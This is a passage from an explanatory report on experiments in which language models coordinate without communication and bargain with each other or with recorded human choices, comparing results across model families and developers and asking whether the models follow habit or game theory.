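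In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) test coordination without communication more cleanly. They gave language models two sets of 14 questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which people tried to choose the same answer as a stranger. The main comparison used Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70B), Qwen 2 and 2.5 (72B), and GPT-oss-20B and 120B. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture.

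Models from the same family matched each other's choices more often than a mixed group did. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often argued at length and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list. Asking the models for the most salient answer also had little effect, but asking for the one most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above.

Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which two players assign each disc on a board to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disc, its new owner gets its value; if not, both lose a fifth of that value. GPT-oss played against recorded human choices, so the results don't show how two AI systems would bargain. The larger and smaller versions both averaged about 28.5 points, but the humans averaged 32.0 against the larger one and only 18.8 against the smaller, so the larger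 model was better at avoiding disputes without scoring less itself. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased GPT-oss's average only from 28.2 to 29.0.

### Bargaining between models from different companies

Language models almost always reach agreement when they can talk. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Under the experiment's assumptions about the cost of delay, this used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains.

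The split depended heavily on which company made the models. When both sides used models from the same company, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI, 50 per cent for Google's Gemini and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. When the best models from different companies bargained with each other, swapping their roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Within a company, a stronger model tended to get a larger share, but between companies the maker could matter more than the model's strength. Qwen's best model kept only 27 per cent as a seller against other companies' models.

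These models can settle because they can revise their offers. If they demanded the same shares in a one-shot demand game, a Qwen buyer would ask for 70 of the 100 and an OpenAI seller for 60, so both would get nothing. With the roles reversed, they would ask for 30 and 40 respectively and leave 30 unclaimed. Real models would probably adjust to the different rules, but the shares they reach when bargaining with copies of themselves would be a poor guide.

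### Shared habit or shared theory?

Two agents might both demand half because equal splits are common in their training data, or because they have worked out the Nash split of a symmetric game. Changing the game can help distinguish these explanations, which their demands alone cannot. If player 2 becomes risk-averse, as in the running example, agents that use Nash's theory should switch to 66.7 and 33.3, while agents that divide equally out of habit should stay at 50. Rewording the instructions without changing the payoffs should not affect agents that use the theory, but it may affect those that rely on habit.

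Most of the evidence points to habit. In Aharon and colleagues' experiment, the models' success depended on their family and on a prompt about culture. In Liang and Xu's experiment, allowing only numerical offers raised the buyer's share from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent when both sides were GPT-5-mini, although the payoffs were the same. Affonso's results are also hard to attribute to a shared solution, because all three rules recommend demanding 50 and some models demanded little more than 30 on average.

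The agents' bargaining also showed some signs of following theory. The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to the agents explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their design produced, and patience matters in the theory of alternating offers. But the models didn't converge on one division.

The two explanations can overlap. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models solve famous games by retrieving textbook answers from their training data instead of computing them. If so, models trained on similar text might agree on a well-known game and disagree on an unfamiliar one with the same structure. Teo proposes testing whether models give the same answers when a game is paraphrased, but reports no experiment, so this remains a hypothesis. Retrieval also wouldn't settle the running example, because textbooks describe several bargaining solutions.

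A shared habit can help agents coordinate better than a shared theory can. Two agents that always ask for half never make incompatible demands, even if they model the game differently. This stops working once one of them can get more than half by walking away from the deal.

An agent's behaviour can also change when its developer releases a new model. In Affonso's cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, but its later small model, GPT-5 Nano, did so only 1.5 per cent of the time. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Demands in bargaining may be more stable, since Affonso found that they were unrelated to cooperation. A developer whose agent relies on how another company's agent behaves would still have to repeat its tests after every update.
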